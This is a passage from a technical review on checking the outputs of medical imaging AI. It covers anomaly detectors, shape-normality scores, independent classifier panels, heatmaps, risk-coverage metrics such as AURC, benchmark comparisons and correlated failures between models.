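5. Raise the alarm if the label is "no finding" and the score is above the cut-off. For a label that reports disease, raise it if the score is low, for instance below the median of the healthy scans.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedIAnomaly*, describe two problems with the third step. The network may rebuild a tumour quite well despite never being trained on one, which hides the tumour. It also rebuilds sharp edges in healthy scans poorly, which raises those scans' scores.

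One study compared thirty methods, all trained only on normal images, on seven datasets. Some rebuild images, while others compare features or learn from artificial defects. The table gives the AUROC for separating abnormal images from normal ones.

| Images | Abnormal cases | Plain autoencoder | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, RSNA | Lung opacity | 0.675 | 0.911 |
| Chest X-ray, VinDr-CXR | 14 kinds of finding | 0.564 | 0.769 |
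| Brain MRI, Brain Tumor | Two kinds of tumour | 0.859 | 0.973 |
| Brain MRI, BraTS2021 | Tumour | 0.826 | 0.859 |
| Retinal photographs, LAG | Glaucoma | 0.790 | 0.856 |
| Skin images, ISIC2018 | Six kinds of lesion other than moles | 0.745 | 0.807 |
| Microscope images, Camelyon16 | Cancer | 0.368 | 0.807 |

A different method scored best on each dataset, so a hospital that must choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower results than the best ones. The safest choice may be an autoencoder that compares the original and rebuilt images using the features of a network trained on everyday photographs. It came within 0.04 of the best result on five of the seven datasets. The high figure for the Brain Tumor dataset is partly due to easy images, since pixel brightness alone reached 0.804.

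An AUROC of 0.769 is low for an alarm. If the scores of normal and abnormal images follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that passes 95% of the normal images would catch only about 27% of the abnormal ones. With an AUROC of 0.973, it would catch about 86%. The alarm would probably catch a smaller share of the classifier's errors, because a disease that the classifier missed is likely to be subtler than average. Cai and colleagues measured how well the scores detect disease, so their results don't show how many of those errors the alarm would catch.

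Test data can also make these detectors look much better than they are. In one public collection of images from inside the bowel, the normal images have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal ones have a black thumbnail or none. A plain autoencoder reached 0.995 on it. In use, healthy scans can look unusual for technical reasons. *Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Tschuchnig and Gadermayr, 2021) cites a warning that healthy scans from a different scanner may score as abnormal. The detector could then flag almost every "no finding" label after a scanner is replaced.

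### A segmentation added only for checking

A more specific check measures the body part that the disease changes. The hospital runs a segmentation program only for this check, scores how normal the resulting shape is, and compares that score with the classifier's label.

Suppose a classifier returns "no finding" for the head CT of an infant with metopic craniosynostosis. In this condition, a seam in the forehead closes too early and the forehead grows into a wedge. The check runs as follows, with invented scores:

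1. A segmentation program outlines the outer surface of the skull.
2. A basic quality check confirms that the outline is complete, because a bad mask would also have an abnormal shape.
3. Another program computes the Mahalanobis distance of the shape from a reference set of healthy skulls of similar age. Other healthy skulls have an average distance of 10, and 99% of them are below 15.
4. This infant's distance is 21. The label is "no finding" but the shape is far outside the healthy range, so the program flags the case and a radiologist looks at the forehead.

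If the classifier had returned "craniosynostosis", the same distance of 21 would have supported the label and raised no alarm.

Suppose another infant has a thin layer of blood between the brain and the skull after a fall, and the classifier again returns "no finding". The outer surface of the skull has the same shape as before the fall, so the distance is 10.4, an ordinary value, and the case passes. A cut-off low enough to flag this infant would also flag many healthy ones, because the blood does not affect the distance. Catching this error requires measuring the blood itself, which means running a second haemorrhage detector.

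The score in this example comes from *Unsupervised Shape Normality Metric for Severity Quantification* by Tao, Bhalodia and colleagues (2020). They fitted it to 74 normal skulls of infants aged 6 to 16 months and tested it on 20 normal skulls and 30 with the condition. Its AUROC was 0.965. Fourteen physicians who rated the deformity of the same skull surfaces averaged 0.886, and the best of them reached 0.946. Combining the ratings of all 31 physicians in the study gave 0.985.

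In these results the score separates deformed skulls from normal ones, but Tao and colleagues did not test it as a check on a classifier. The score correlated with the severity estimated from the physicians' ratings (0.75), so mild cases tend to score closer to normal. A classifier probably also misses mild cases most often, so the score could catch a much smaller share of its errors than an AUROC of 0.965 suggests. Twenty normal skulls are also too few to set a cut-off that 99% of healthy infants would score below.

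The same team tried the score on thigh bones, upper arm bones and shoulder blades. Distances that covered only the main ways healthy bones vary did much worse than the full distance. A diseased joint can differ from healthy ones in ways that healthy ones hardly differ from each other, so a distance that leaves out those small variations can miss the disease. Tao and colleagues keep the directions with little variation and give them all the same small variance, which also avoids the near-zero variances that spoiled the distances in the liver study by Woodland and colleagues.

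Sometimes a single measurement is enough to check a label. Doctors often judge whether a heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly) by dividing its width by the width of the chest on an X-ray, and a ratio above 0.5 usually counts as enlarged. In *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2020) calculated this ratio from automatic heart and lung masks. Experts accepted the measurements without changes in 782 of 1,022 images. Almost a quarter of the measurements were therefore not good enough for a report, so many conflicts with the classifier's label would come from errors in the check itself.

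Even among the 782 accepted measurements, 176 conflicted with the "cardiomegaly" or "no cardiomegaly" label in the public datasets. In one dataset, 75 of 185 images labelled "no cardiomegaly" had a ratio of at least 0.5. When Chamveha and colleagues inspected such images, they found many mildly enlarged hearts that the labels had left out. These labels came from radiology reports, so the study shows how often the rule raises an alarm but not how many classifier errors it would catch.

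In most conflicts, the ratio was only slightly above 0.5. In a larger sample, 33% of the "no cardiomegaly" images from the NIH dataset had a ratio above 0.5, but only 5.5% were above 0.6. These percentages are approximate because the study's accuracy figures don't quite match this distribution. Setting the alarm at 0.6 would greatly reduce the work of checking alarms but would miss mild cases. The X-rays in this sample also passed through the chest from front to back, which makes the heart look larger and probably caused some of the conflicts.

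A segmentation model added as a check may be more accurate than the classifier. *Deep Learning Models for Calculation of Cardiothoracic Ratio from Chest Radiographs* (2021) cites a comparison in which segmentation detected cardiomegaly better than direct classification and needed fewer training images. A hospital that finds the same on its own scans should consider making the segmentation-based measurement its primary system.

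### A panel of independent classifiers

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, checked a commercial haemorrhage detector with a panel of five other networks. They had no access to the product's internals, and the method needs only its label:

1. Train five networks of different designs to answer the same question. Fang and colleagues used 18,370 labelled head CTs from a public competition.
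2. Run each new scan through the commercial product and, separately, through all five networks.
3. Count how many of the five give the same label as the product.
4. Convert the count into higher, unchanged or lower confidence. For "haemorrhage", five matching labels mean higher confidence, three or four leave it unchanged, and two or fewer lower it. For "no haemorrhage", five mean higher confidence, one to four leave it unchanged, and only zero lowers it.

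They tested the panel on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage. In the table, "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's label. Only this reading of the published counts gives 1,315 haemorrhages.

| Product's label | Panel | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | All five agree | 632 | 21 |
| Positive | At least one disagrees | 151 | 39 |
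| Negative | All five agree | 847 | 117 |
| Negative | At least one disagrees | 697 | 415 |

The product missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages. At least one network disagreed with it on 415 of those misses. If a radiologist rechecked every scan without full agreement, they would read 1,302 scans (45% of the total), which include 454 of the product's 592 errors (77%). This is much better than rechecking 45% at random, but it is a lot of scans.

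Fang and colleagues chose confidence levels that give a shorter list. A "no haemorrhage" label gets lower confidence only if all five networks detect a haemorrhage. If only four do, the label stays in the unchanged group. Even this strict rule is hard to justify where haemorrhages are rare. When the researchers resampled the data so that 5% of patients had a haemorrhage, checking the flagged negative labels improved accuracy by 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

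The whole panel agreed with the wrong label in 117 missed haemorrhages. Most of the 138 errors with full agreement involved very faint haemorrhages or features that closely resembled a haemorrhage. Full agreement is still informative, since 12% of the negative labels with full agreement were wrong, compared with 26% of all negative labels. But a radiologist who reads "higher confidence" may look less carefully at the 117 scans with missed haemorrhages.

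The panel may also not be fully independent of the product, because Fang and colleagues didn't know whether the product's developers had trained on the same public scans. They therefore repeated the test with an open-source classifier, training it on half of the public data and the panel on the other half. The results were similar.

The need for labelled scans is the main obstacle to copying this design for another disease. In the 2025 study, the benefit of more training scans levelled off after about 10,000. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) puts that point at roughly 4,600, about a quarter of the full set. Four or five networks were enough in both. The 2026 brief also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital should check the panel separately for the groups it treats.

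There is less evidence here than for segmentation, where Joham and colleagues compared shape, image, registration and ensemble detectors on the same masks, and other teams have run similar comparisons. The panel was tested directly on a commercial classifier's errors, but only for one disease, at one institution and without another detector for comparison. The studies above measured how well image normality scores and added shape measurements recognize disease, and the value of these measures as a check on a classifier is inferred from that.

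### Heatmaps and confidence scores

Some classifiers also return a heatmap that marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the label. A user could treat the heatmap as a kind of mask and distrust the label if the heatmap lies in an odd place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this idea with two chest X-ray classifiers trained on NIH data. They ran each classifier on 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present on a particular X-ray. The X-rays came from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

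Each heatmap's score was the share of its heat that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the score is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, while an evenly spread heatmap scores 1. For one of the classifiers, a convolutional network, this score separated correct from wrong positive findings with an AUROC of 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The classifier's own confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the cut-off, did better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

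Combining the heatmap score with confidence didn't help. On the NIH data, more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the combined detector learned to treat such heatmaps as a sign of error. On the Hanoi data the relationship was reversed, and adding the heatmap score made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false positive rests on strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct positive.

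Confidence was only modestly useful for detecting false positives. It was better for detecting missed findings, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84 for the convolutional network, because many missed findings had outputs just below the cut-off. A product that returns only a label does not provide this information.

In the same study, the convolutional network found less than 1% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, compared with 42% at the NIH. It still ranked patients with and without oedema well, with an AUROC above 0.82, so the main problem was a cut-off that didn't suit the new hospital. The labels alone would have hidden this, because they would have shown only a long run of patients without oedema. With the scores and a sample of diagnosed patients, the hospital could have chosen a better cut-off, so it is worth asking the vendor for the scores before building a second detector.

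## Measuring how well a detector finds failures

Many of the detectors above did well at a related task, such as recognizing unfamiliar scans or diseased patients. Before a hospital relies on one, someone should test it on the mistakes of the primary system it will watch. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the version of the primary system. An update can change which cases fail, and two detectors are only directly comparable if they score the same masks.
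2. Collect cases with reference masks, including some from hospitals and scanners that contributed nothing to the training data.
3. Run the primary system and let the detector score every result without access to the reference masks.
4. Rank the cases from most to least trusted.
5. Compute the error of each result from its reference mask, usually as 1 minus Dice, and measure how much error remains among the accepted cases as more of the others go to a reviewer.

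The test should also include cases the detector can't score, for example because the mask is empty, since leaving them out hides some of the worst failures. In a ranking from most to least trusted, such a case goes last if someone would check it in practice and first if it would pass unnoticed.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A detector can accept only its most trusted case, the two most trusted, and so on up to all n cases. The share of cases it accepts is the *coverage*, and their average error is the *selective risk*. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average selective risk over all n possibilities:

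$$R_k = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_k}{k}, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_n}{n},$$

where r₁ is the error of the most trusted case, r₂ that of the next, and Rₖ the selective risk with k accepted cases. Lower is better. Take four cases whose errors, in the detector's order, are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The ideal order is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6.

| Accepted cases | Average error, detector's order | Average error, ideal order |
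|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AURC (average of the column) | 0.2625 | 0.1875 |

Even the ideal order has an AURC above zero, because reordering the cases doesn't improve their masks. The *excess AURC* subtracts this unavoidable part, which leaves 0.2625 − 0.1875 = 0.075 for this detector. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the average error of all cases, here 0.3, so its excess is 0.1125. The *normalized AURC* is the detector's excess divided by that of a random order, here 0.075 / 0.1125 ≈ 0.67. It is 0 for the ideal order and 1 for a random one.

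Excess AURC depends partly on how accurate the primary system is, although *ValUES* (2024) and *Better than Average* (2026) both use it for segmentation on the grounds that it doesn't. If all four errors in the example were ten times smaller, the excess for the same order would also be ten times smaller, at 0.0075, while the normalized AURC would still be 0.67. Excess values from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

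Zenk and colleagues prefer plain AURC because some detectors change the primary system. An ensemble usually merges its members' masks into a slightly better one, and adding dropout layers can make a network worse. Plain AURC includes these effects, and a hospital cares about the error that remains, whatever its cause. If the hospital already has a target, such as an average Dice of 0.9 among accepted masks, Zenk and colleagues suggest comparing detectors at that point on the curve instead of averaging over the whole curve.

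AURC depends heavily on the most trusted cases, because they remain among the accepted cases at almost every cut-off. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes it as a weighted average error,

$$\text{AURC} = -E\big[\ln(1-G(s))\cdot \ell\big],$$

where ℓ is the error of a case and G(s) is the share of cases with a lower confidence score. With 100 cases, the top one has about 5.2% of the total weight and the last one 0.01%. A single bad mask at the top can thus decide a comparison between two detectors.

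In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose a variant of AURC that divides the total error of the accepted cases by the number of all cases. This lowers the top case's share of the weight to about 2%. They report that the change substantially altered the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six classification datasets. AURC's heavy weight on the top case is defensible, because a hospital wants to avoid a bad mask that the detector trusts most. But recomputing AURC without the top few cases is worthwhile to see whether the result depends on them.

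### What other measures leave out

AUROC compares failures with good results, so it requires a definition of failure. In the example with four cases, only the mask with an error of 0.6 counts as a failure at a Dice cut-off of 0.65. The detector ranks that mask as more reliable than two of the three good ones, so its AUROC is 0.33. At a cut-off of 0.75, the mask with an error of 0.3 also counts as a failure, and the AUROC rises to 0.75 although the ranking is the same. AUROC also does not measure how far a mask falls below the cut-off.

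*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) points out that the ROC curve doesn't show how many cases a reviewer would have to check. It also proves that, for two classifiers of equal accuracy, one detector is at least as good as the other everywhere on the ROC curve if and only if the same is true on the risk-coverage curve. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the choice between the two kinds of curve therefore matters mainly when the detectors' curves cross.

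Spearman rank correlation needs no cut-off but ignores how large the errors are. Zenk and colleagues give an example of four masks with errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Swapping the last two lowers it by the same amount, although both masks are bad and their order hardly matters. AURC rises by 0.1 after the harmful first swap but by less than 0.002 after the second.

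Pearson correlation takes the size of the errors into account, but it measures how well a straight line fits. A detector can rank cases well and still have a low Pearson correlation if its score is not linearly related to the error. On prostate scans in the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, the average entropy of a single network had a Pearson correlation of 0.29 with mask quality but a rank correlation of 0.70.

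Mean absolute error applies only to detectors that predict the Dice score itself, and it is a poor measure of how well they rank masks. A detector whose predictions are all 0.2 too low has an error of 0.2 but ranks the masks perfectly. Giving every mask the average score does not rank them at all, yet on the prostate masks of Isaksson and colleagues it had a smaller error than the trained network.

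None of these measures reflects how good the primary system's masks are, but they are still useful alongside AURC. In particular, a rank correlation shows whether a detector with its own ensemble ranks cases better or just has better masks to rank.

### A benchmark with six datasets

Zenk and colleagues (journal version, 2025) compared detectors under the same conditions on five sets of three-dimensional scans and one simplified two-dimensional set.

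| Dataset | Training cases | Test cases | How the test cases differ from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 100 | Half have low-grade tumours, which are rare in training |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 450 | 390 come from three other scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 92 | 86 come from five other institutions |
| Covid-19 lung lesions, CT | 160 | 109 | 70 come from other institutions |
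| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | No deliberate difference |
| Brain tumour, single MRI slices | 939 | 1,565 | Four artificially damaged copies of each of 313 images |

The researchers divided each training set in five ways and, for each division, trained five networks with different random starting values, which gave 25 networks per dataset. The five networks from each division formed an ensemble. Repeating the comparison for all five divisions showed how much the results depended on the training run.

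The detectors included voxel entropy averaged in several ways, pairwise Dice between ensemble members or dropout runs, a network that predicts the Dice score, the Mahalanobis distance of internal features, and a shape VAE. The table gives the average AURC in Dice points (0.01), and lower is better. Values are comparable only within a column, because some datasets are much harder to segment than others.

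| Detector | Brain | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney | Brain slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Dice, ensemble | 10.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Pairwise Dice, dropout | 11.3 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Predicted Dice, single network | 11.5 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Feature distance, single network | 15.3 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 28.5 | 15.1 | 13.3 |
| Shape VAE, on ensemble masks | 22.5 | 19.3 | 25.8 | 37.4 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
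| Average entropy, single network | 20.1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 16.1 | 15.1 |

Pairwise Dice between ensemble members came first on every dataset. On the Covid-19 scans, its AURC was 12.5 points lower than average entropy's, so the accepted masks were that much better on average over all cut-offs. Some of this gain comes from the ensemble's better masks, but the ranking was good too, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.88 on the five three-dimensional datasets. Dropout had slightly higher rank correlations than the ensemble on the kidney and prostate cases (0.77 and 0.84, compared with 0.75 and 0.81). It is a good alternative for a team that can't train five networks.

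Even pairwise Dice missed some failures, such as a kidney scan in which all members agreed on a wrong region. It also differed considerably from the true Dice score in a Covid-19 example. This difference does not harm the ranking, but it means a pairwise Dice of 0.8 cannot be read as a predicted Dice of 0.8.

The performance of detectors that learn from examples of good and bad masks depended on the size of the training set. The network that predicts the Dice score performed close to pairwise Dice on brain, heart and kidney scans but did badly on the prostate, where it had only 26 training cases. Zenk and colleagues also trained a random forest on five simple features, such as the size of the mask and the average confidence inside it. The forest beat average entropy by up to 9.3 points on five of the six datasets but was 11.5 points worse on the prostate.

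Feature distance was the best detector of unfamiliar scans on most datasets but never ranked higher than third in the table for finding failures. A team that tested only for unfamiliar scans would have picked it. When Zenk and colleagues measured error by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice, feature distance sometimes came first on the Covid-19 scans, but the ranking of the detectors otherwise changed little.

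The shape VAE ranged from third place on the prostate to last on the brain, heart and Covid-19 scans. Its third place is partly due to the ensemble's better masks, since average entropy had a higher rank correlation on the prostate (0.70, compared with the VAE's 0.65). On the brain tumours, the VAE's correlation was −0.22, so masks with more normal shapes tended to be worse. It was close to zero on the kidney and Covid-19 scans, which is unsurprising for tumours and scattered lesions.

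The heart result is harder to explain, because the VAE's rank correlation was only 0.14 even though the heart has a typical shape. One possible reason is that Zenk and colleagues used the VAE's training loss as the score, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly used the Dice score between the mask and its rebuilt version. A larger mask has a longer edge, so its loss may be larger even if the mask is correct. The heart masks varied a lot in size because each patient contributed one scan of the filled heart and one of the contracted heart.

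### Ranking hospitals or ranking cases

If a test ranks scans from several hospitals together, a detector can do well just by identifying which hospital each scan came from. Suppose two masks from hospital A have errors of 0.05 and 0.15, and two from hospital B have errors of 0.60 and 0.80. If a detector rates both masks from A as more reliable than those from B but reverses the order within each hospital, the errors in its ranking, from most to least reliable, are 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.60.

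When the detector ranks all four cases together, its excess AURC is 0.042, about a fifth of the 0.196 expected from a random order. Within each hospital, its excess is twice that expected from a random order, so a radiologist at hospital B who used it to choose which mask to check would check the better one.

In November 2026, Joham and colleagues published a comparison that reports both pooled and within-site results. They used 86 prostate scans from five hospitals and 320 hippocampi from two datasets. Each organ had one segmentation model, trained at a single site. For the *pooled* result, they ranked all test cases of an organ together. For the *within-site* result, they calculated the excess AURC separately for each site and averaged the values, giving each site equal weight.

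The table gives the within-site excess AURC in Dice points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The team calculated these intervals by redrawing each site's cases at random 2,000 times and recalculating the result each time.

| Detector | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (RCA) | 2.2 [1.2, 3.6] | 1.9 [1.3, 2.5] |
| Shape features of the mask | 2.8 [1.3, 4.3] | 2.6 [2.1, 3.2] |
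| DINOv3 features under the mask | 3.0 [1.5, 4.2] | 2.2 [1.7, 2.6] |
| Pairwise Dice, ensemble | 3.7 [1.4, 5.7] | about 1.5 |

The ensemble's value of 1.5 for the hippocampus follows from its differences from the shape and DINOv3 scores. The team calculated these differences on the same redrawn cases, which is more precise than comparing two separate intervals. On the hippocampus, the shape score was 1.10 points worse than the ensemble [0.56, 1.64], and DINOv3 was 0.67 points worse [0.01, 1.27]. On the prostate, neither differed clearly from the ensemble.

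Neither score differed clearly from registration on either organ, but that doesn't prove they are equally good. The shape score was 0.53 points worse than registration on the prostate, with an interval from −0.76 to 2.22, so its true excess could be about twice as large. For the hippocampus, the intervals may also be slightly too narrow, because the team counted each hippocampus as a separate case, and the left and right ones of the same patient are probably about equally hard to segment.

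The pooled results differ from those within sites. On the prostate, the pooled excess was 1.4 points [1.0, 1.7] for the shape score, 1.7 [1.2, 2.2] for registration and 3.8 [2.8, 4.9] for DINOv3. On the hippocampus, it was 2.9 [2.3, 3.6] for the shape score, 1.8 [1.2, 2.7] for registration and 2.2 [1.8, 2.5] for DINOv3. Averaged over both organs, the ensemble and registration did best. Within sites, the shape score and DINOv3 did not differ clearly on either organ, so the pooled results alone are not enough to conclude that shape is better after a change of scanner and DINOv3 after a change of patients.

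The DINOv3 score for the whole image, which ignores the mask, is the clearest case of a detector that mostly recognizes hospitals. On the prostate, its excess was 6.6 points pooled and 7.3 within sites. The averages and spreads of the Dice scores suggest that a random order would have an excess of roughly 15 to 20 points pooled and about 10 within sites. The whole-image score is therefore much better than chance at sorting the pooled cases but only a little better within a hospital. By the same rough estimate, a random order would have a within-site excess of about 8 points on the hippocampus, so all four detectors in the table are far better than chance there.

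Even when sites are weighted equally, their average mainly reflects the hospitals where quality varies most. At one hospital, the prostate Dice scores had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, so even a random order would have a small excess there. At another, the standard deviation was 22.4 points. This emphasis is reasonable for failure detection, but a table with one row per hospital would be more informative.

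Pooled results are still useful for a central team that checks masks from many hospitals, because reviewing all the scans from the worst hospital first is a good use of the team's time. But for the hippocampus, 270 of the 320 cases came from one dataset, so the pooled result is weak evidence of how well a detector works on the other. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of result.

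### Why the two studies rate shape scores differently

The shape VAE was among the worst detectors in the benchmark, while Joham and colleagues' shape score nearly matched registration. Most of this difference comes from the choice of organs. Four of the six benchmark datasets involve tumours or lung lesions. Joham and colleagues tested only two organs with a consistent shape, and they expect lesions to need a detector that uses the image.

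The two studies mostly agree on the prostate. Both took their scans from the same public collection and probably used the same 86 cases from other hospitals. The VAE's performance relative to the other detectors was also best on that dataset.

Measuring the shape directly may also work better than rebuilding it with a VAE. On the prostate, the VAE's AURC was 2.8 points higher than that of pairwise Dice on the same masks, so its excess must be at least 2.8 points. The shape features of Joham and colleagues had a pooled excess of 1.4 points. This comparison is only a hint, because the two studies used different segmentation networks and the benchmark added six scans from the training hospital.

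The studies also assume different levels of access to the primary system. Zenk and colleagues could retrain it and read its internal features. Joham and colleagues wanted a detector for a hospital that has only the scan, the finished mask and summary numbers from a reference set, and they included the ensemble for comparison.

Zenk and colleagues ranked all the test cases of each dataset together, so some of their detectors, possibly including pairwise Dice, may have scored better by separating harder hospitals from easier ones. Joham and colleagues found that pairwise Dice was best within sites on the hippocampus, but on the prostate its average was the highest of the four, with a wide interval. Its six first places are therefore limited evidence of an advantage within a single hospital.

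When a hospital has only the mask, a shape score is a reasonable choice for a single organ with a consistent shape. The heart result is a reason to test the score on the intended organ first. The evidence is against using it alone for tumours or lesions. A hospital that can run several models should probably start with pairwise Dice and add a shape score if its own tests show a benefit.

### Faults in a test and how to spot them

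Good segmentation systems rarely fail, so researchers often produce bad masks on purpose. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017), the paper that introduced RCA, found no failures for organs such as the liver, heart and lungs, so the team weakened one of its segmentation programs by limiting the depth of its decision trees. On the resulting masks, two versions of RCA gave estimates that correlated with the true Dice scores at 0.85 and 0.88. This shows that RCA can recognize poor masks of these organs, but a program that hasn't been weakened may make different mistakes.

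Zenk and colleagues object to artificial masks because such masks may represent failures that never happen in practice, and because they can't be used to test detectors that need the primary system's internal signals or an ensemble. Damaging the image instead avoids both problems if the damage is realistic, because the primary system still produces the mask. It is a warning sign when a paper describes in detail how the bad masks were made but doesn't report how often the real system fails. Results for real and artificial failures should be reported separately, and a detector trained on one kind of damage should be tested on another.

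A test at a single site may also give the wrong impression. On the benchmark's brain tumour scans, the network that predicts the Dice score was almost as good as pairwise Dice with dropout (11.5 and 11.3), but on the prostate scans the gap was 7 points. The usual sign of a single-site test is a random split of one collection into training and test cases. A hospital that builds a detector only for itself can test it on its own scans, but it should repeat the test after replacing a scanner. If a paper uses several sites, it is worth checking whether it gives results for each.

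The precision of a recall estimate depends more on the number of failures in the test set than on the number of scans. If the test set contains 10 failures and the detector catches 9, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%. At a failure rate of 5%, finding 100 failures takes about 2,000 scans with reference masks. A paper that reports the total number of scans but not the number of failures may have tested its detector on very few failures. Adding scans from hospitals where segmentation is more difficult gives more failures for the same effort spent drawing masks, but the share of alarms that are false will then differ from everyday use.

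The last common fault is choosing the cut-off on the test cases. Suppose a test set has 12 failures and the team sets the cut-off so that the detector just catches the least suspicious one. This guarantees 100% recall on the test set. But a new failure from the same population has a 1 in 13 chance of looking even less suspicious, so the expected recall on new failures is 92%, and it may be lower at another hospital. A recall of 100% on few failures is a reason to check whether the team chose the cut-off on separate cases.

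AURC needs no cut-off, but it is also too favourable if the team used the test cases to choose the network layer, the length of the latent code or the best of several detectors. It is safest to make all these choices on one group of patients and keep at least one whole hospital for a single final test.

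## Testing whether the detector misses the same cases as the primary system

On one kidney scan in the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, all five networks in the ensemble marked masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney. Their pairwise Dice was high because they marked the same wrong region, so comparing their outputs did not reveal the failure. A rule that a patient has at most two kidneys might have caught it.

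In other examples from the same benchmark, all the networks failed but the detector still caught the failure. On a brain tumour image with a brightness gradient across it, the networks all seemed to rely on brightness and produced wrong masks, but the masks differed enough to reveal the failure. Prostate scans made with a coil in the rectum, a type absent from the training data, gave unstable masks that rarely matched. The kidney scans, by contrast, came from the same collection as the training data. Networks may disagree more on unusual images than on ordinary-looking ones, but a few hand-picked examples can't establish that.

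### What dependence costs

Suppose a hospital checks its primary system with another segmentation program, and each fails on 5% of scans. If the failures are independent, both programs fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of scans, or 25 in 10,000. Independence is unlikely, because some scans are hard for any program. If φ is the correlation between the two programs' failures (counting a failure as 1 and a good mask as 0), and p₁ and p₂ are their failure rates, then

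$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With φ = 0.5 and both failure rates at 5%, the two programs both fail on 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, of scans. That is 263 scans in 10,000, compared with 25 if the failures were independent. The checking program therefore fails on roughly half of the scans on which the primary system fails. If the checking program's overall failure rate is 10%, the same correlation means that it fails on about three quarters of the scans on which the primary system fails.

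However, two programs can fail on the same scan and still disagree. Suppose a hippocampus has 3,000 voxels, and one program leaves out the front third while the other leaves out the back third. Each mask then has 2,000 voxels and a Dice score of 0.80 against the true hippocampus. The masks share only the middle 1,000 voxels, so the Dice score between them is 2 × 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.50, which should set off an alarm. If both programs leave out the front third, each mask still scores 0.80 against the true hippocampus, but the Dice score between them is 1. An audit therefore has to measure how much the errors overlap within a scan as well as how often both programs fail on the same scan.

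A detector can miss a failure even when its errors only partly overlap with the primary system's. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) compares a network that outlines polyps in images of the bowel with a separate "referee" network. In one example, the two networks' masks had a Dice score of 0.793 with each other, but the primary network's mask had a Dice score of only 0.467 against the ground truth. An alarm set to go off when agreement fell below 0.7 would have missed this failure.

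A shape score produces no mask, so it can't make the same segmentation error as the primary system. The equivalent of a joint failure is a bad mask that the score doesn't flag. If the primary system fails on 5% of scans and the score flags 80% of those failures, 1% of all scans are silent failures. The score's alarms shouldn't be independent of the primary system's failures, because it would then flag good masks as often as bad ones. It matters whether the missed 20% are scattered or have something in common. If most of them come from patients who have had surgery, the detector is nearly useless for those patients, even though it flags 80% of failures overall.

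### How often different models fail together

The most detailed measurements of shared failures come from CoFailMed, an audit that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They took 11 public image networks that other teams had trained on large collections of pictures. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a very simple output layer on top to mark a structure. They trained this layer four times per network, from different random starting values. Then they calculated how strongly the Dice scores of each pair of models correlated across the test images.

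| Task | Test images | Correlation, shared weights or release | Correlation, other pairs | Effective size of four different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 120 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.56 |
| Left heart chamber, MRI | 977 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.65 |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 3,365 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 1.83 |
| Optic cup, retinal photographs | 95 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 2.42 |
| Optic disc, retinal photographs | 95 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 2.92 |

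Most pairs in the "shared" column use the same network with a newly trained output layer. The rest combine two sizes of DINOv2 from the same release.

The last column converts the failure correlations into a number of models. For each scan, take the share of the M models that fail. If each model's failures have variance σ² and the models are independent, this share has a variance of σ²/M. If their failures have an average correlation ρ, the variance rises to σ²[1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M. The *effective size* is the number of independent models that would give the same variance:

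$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

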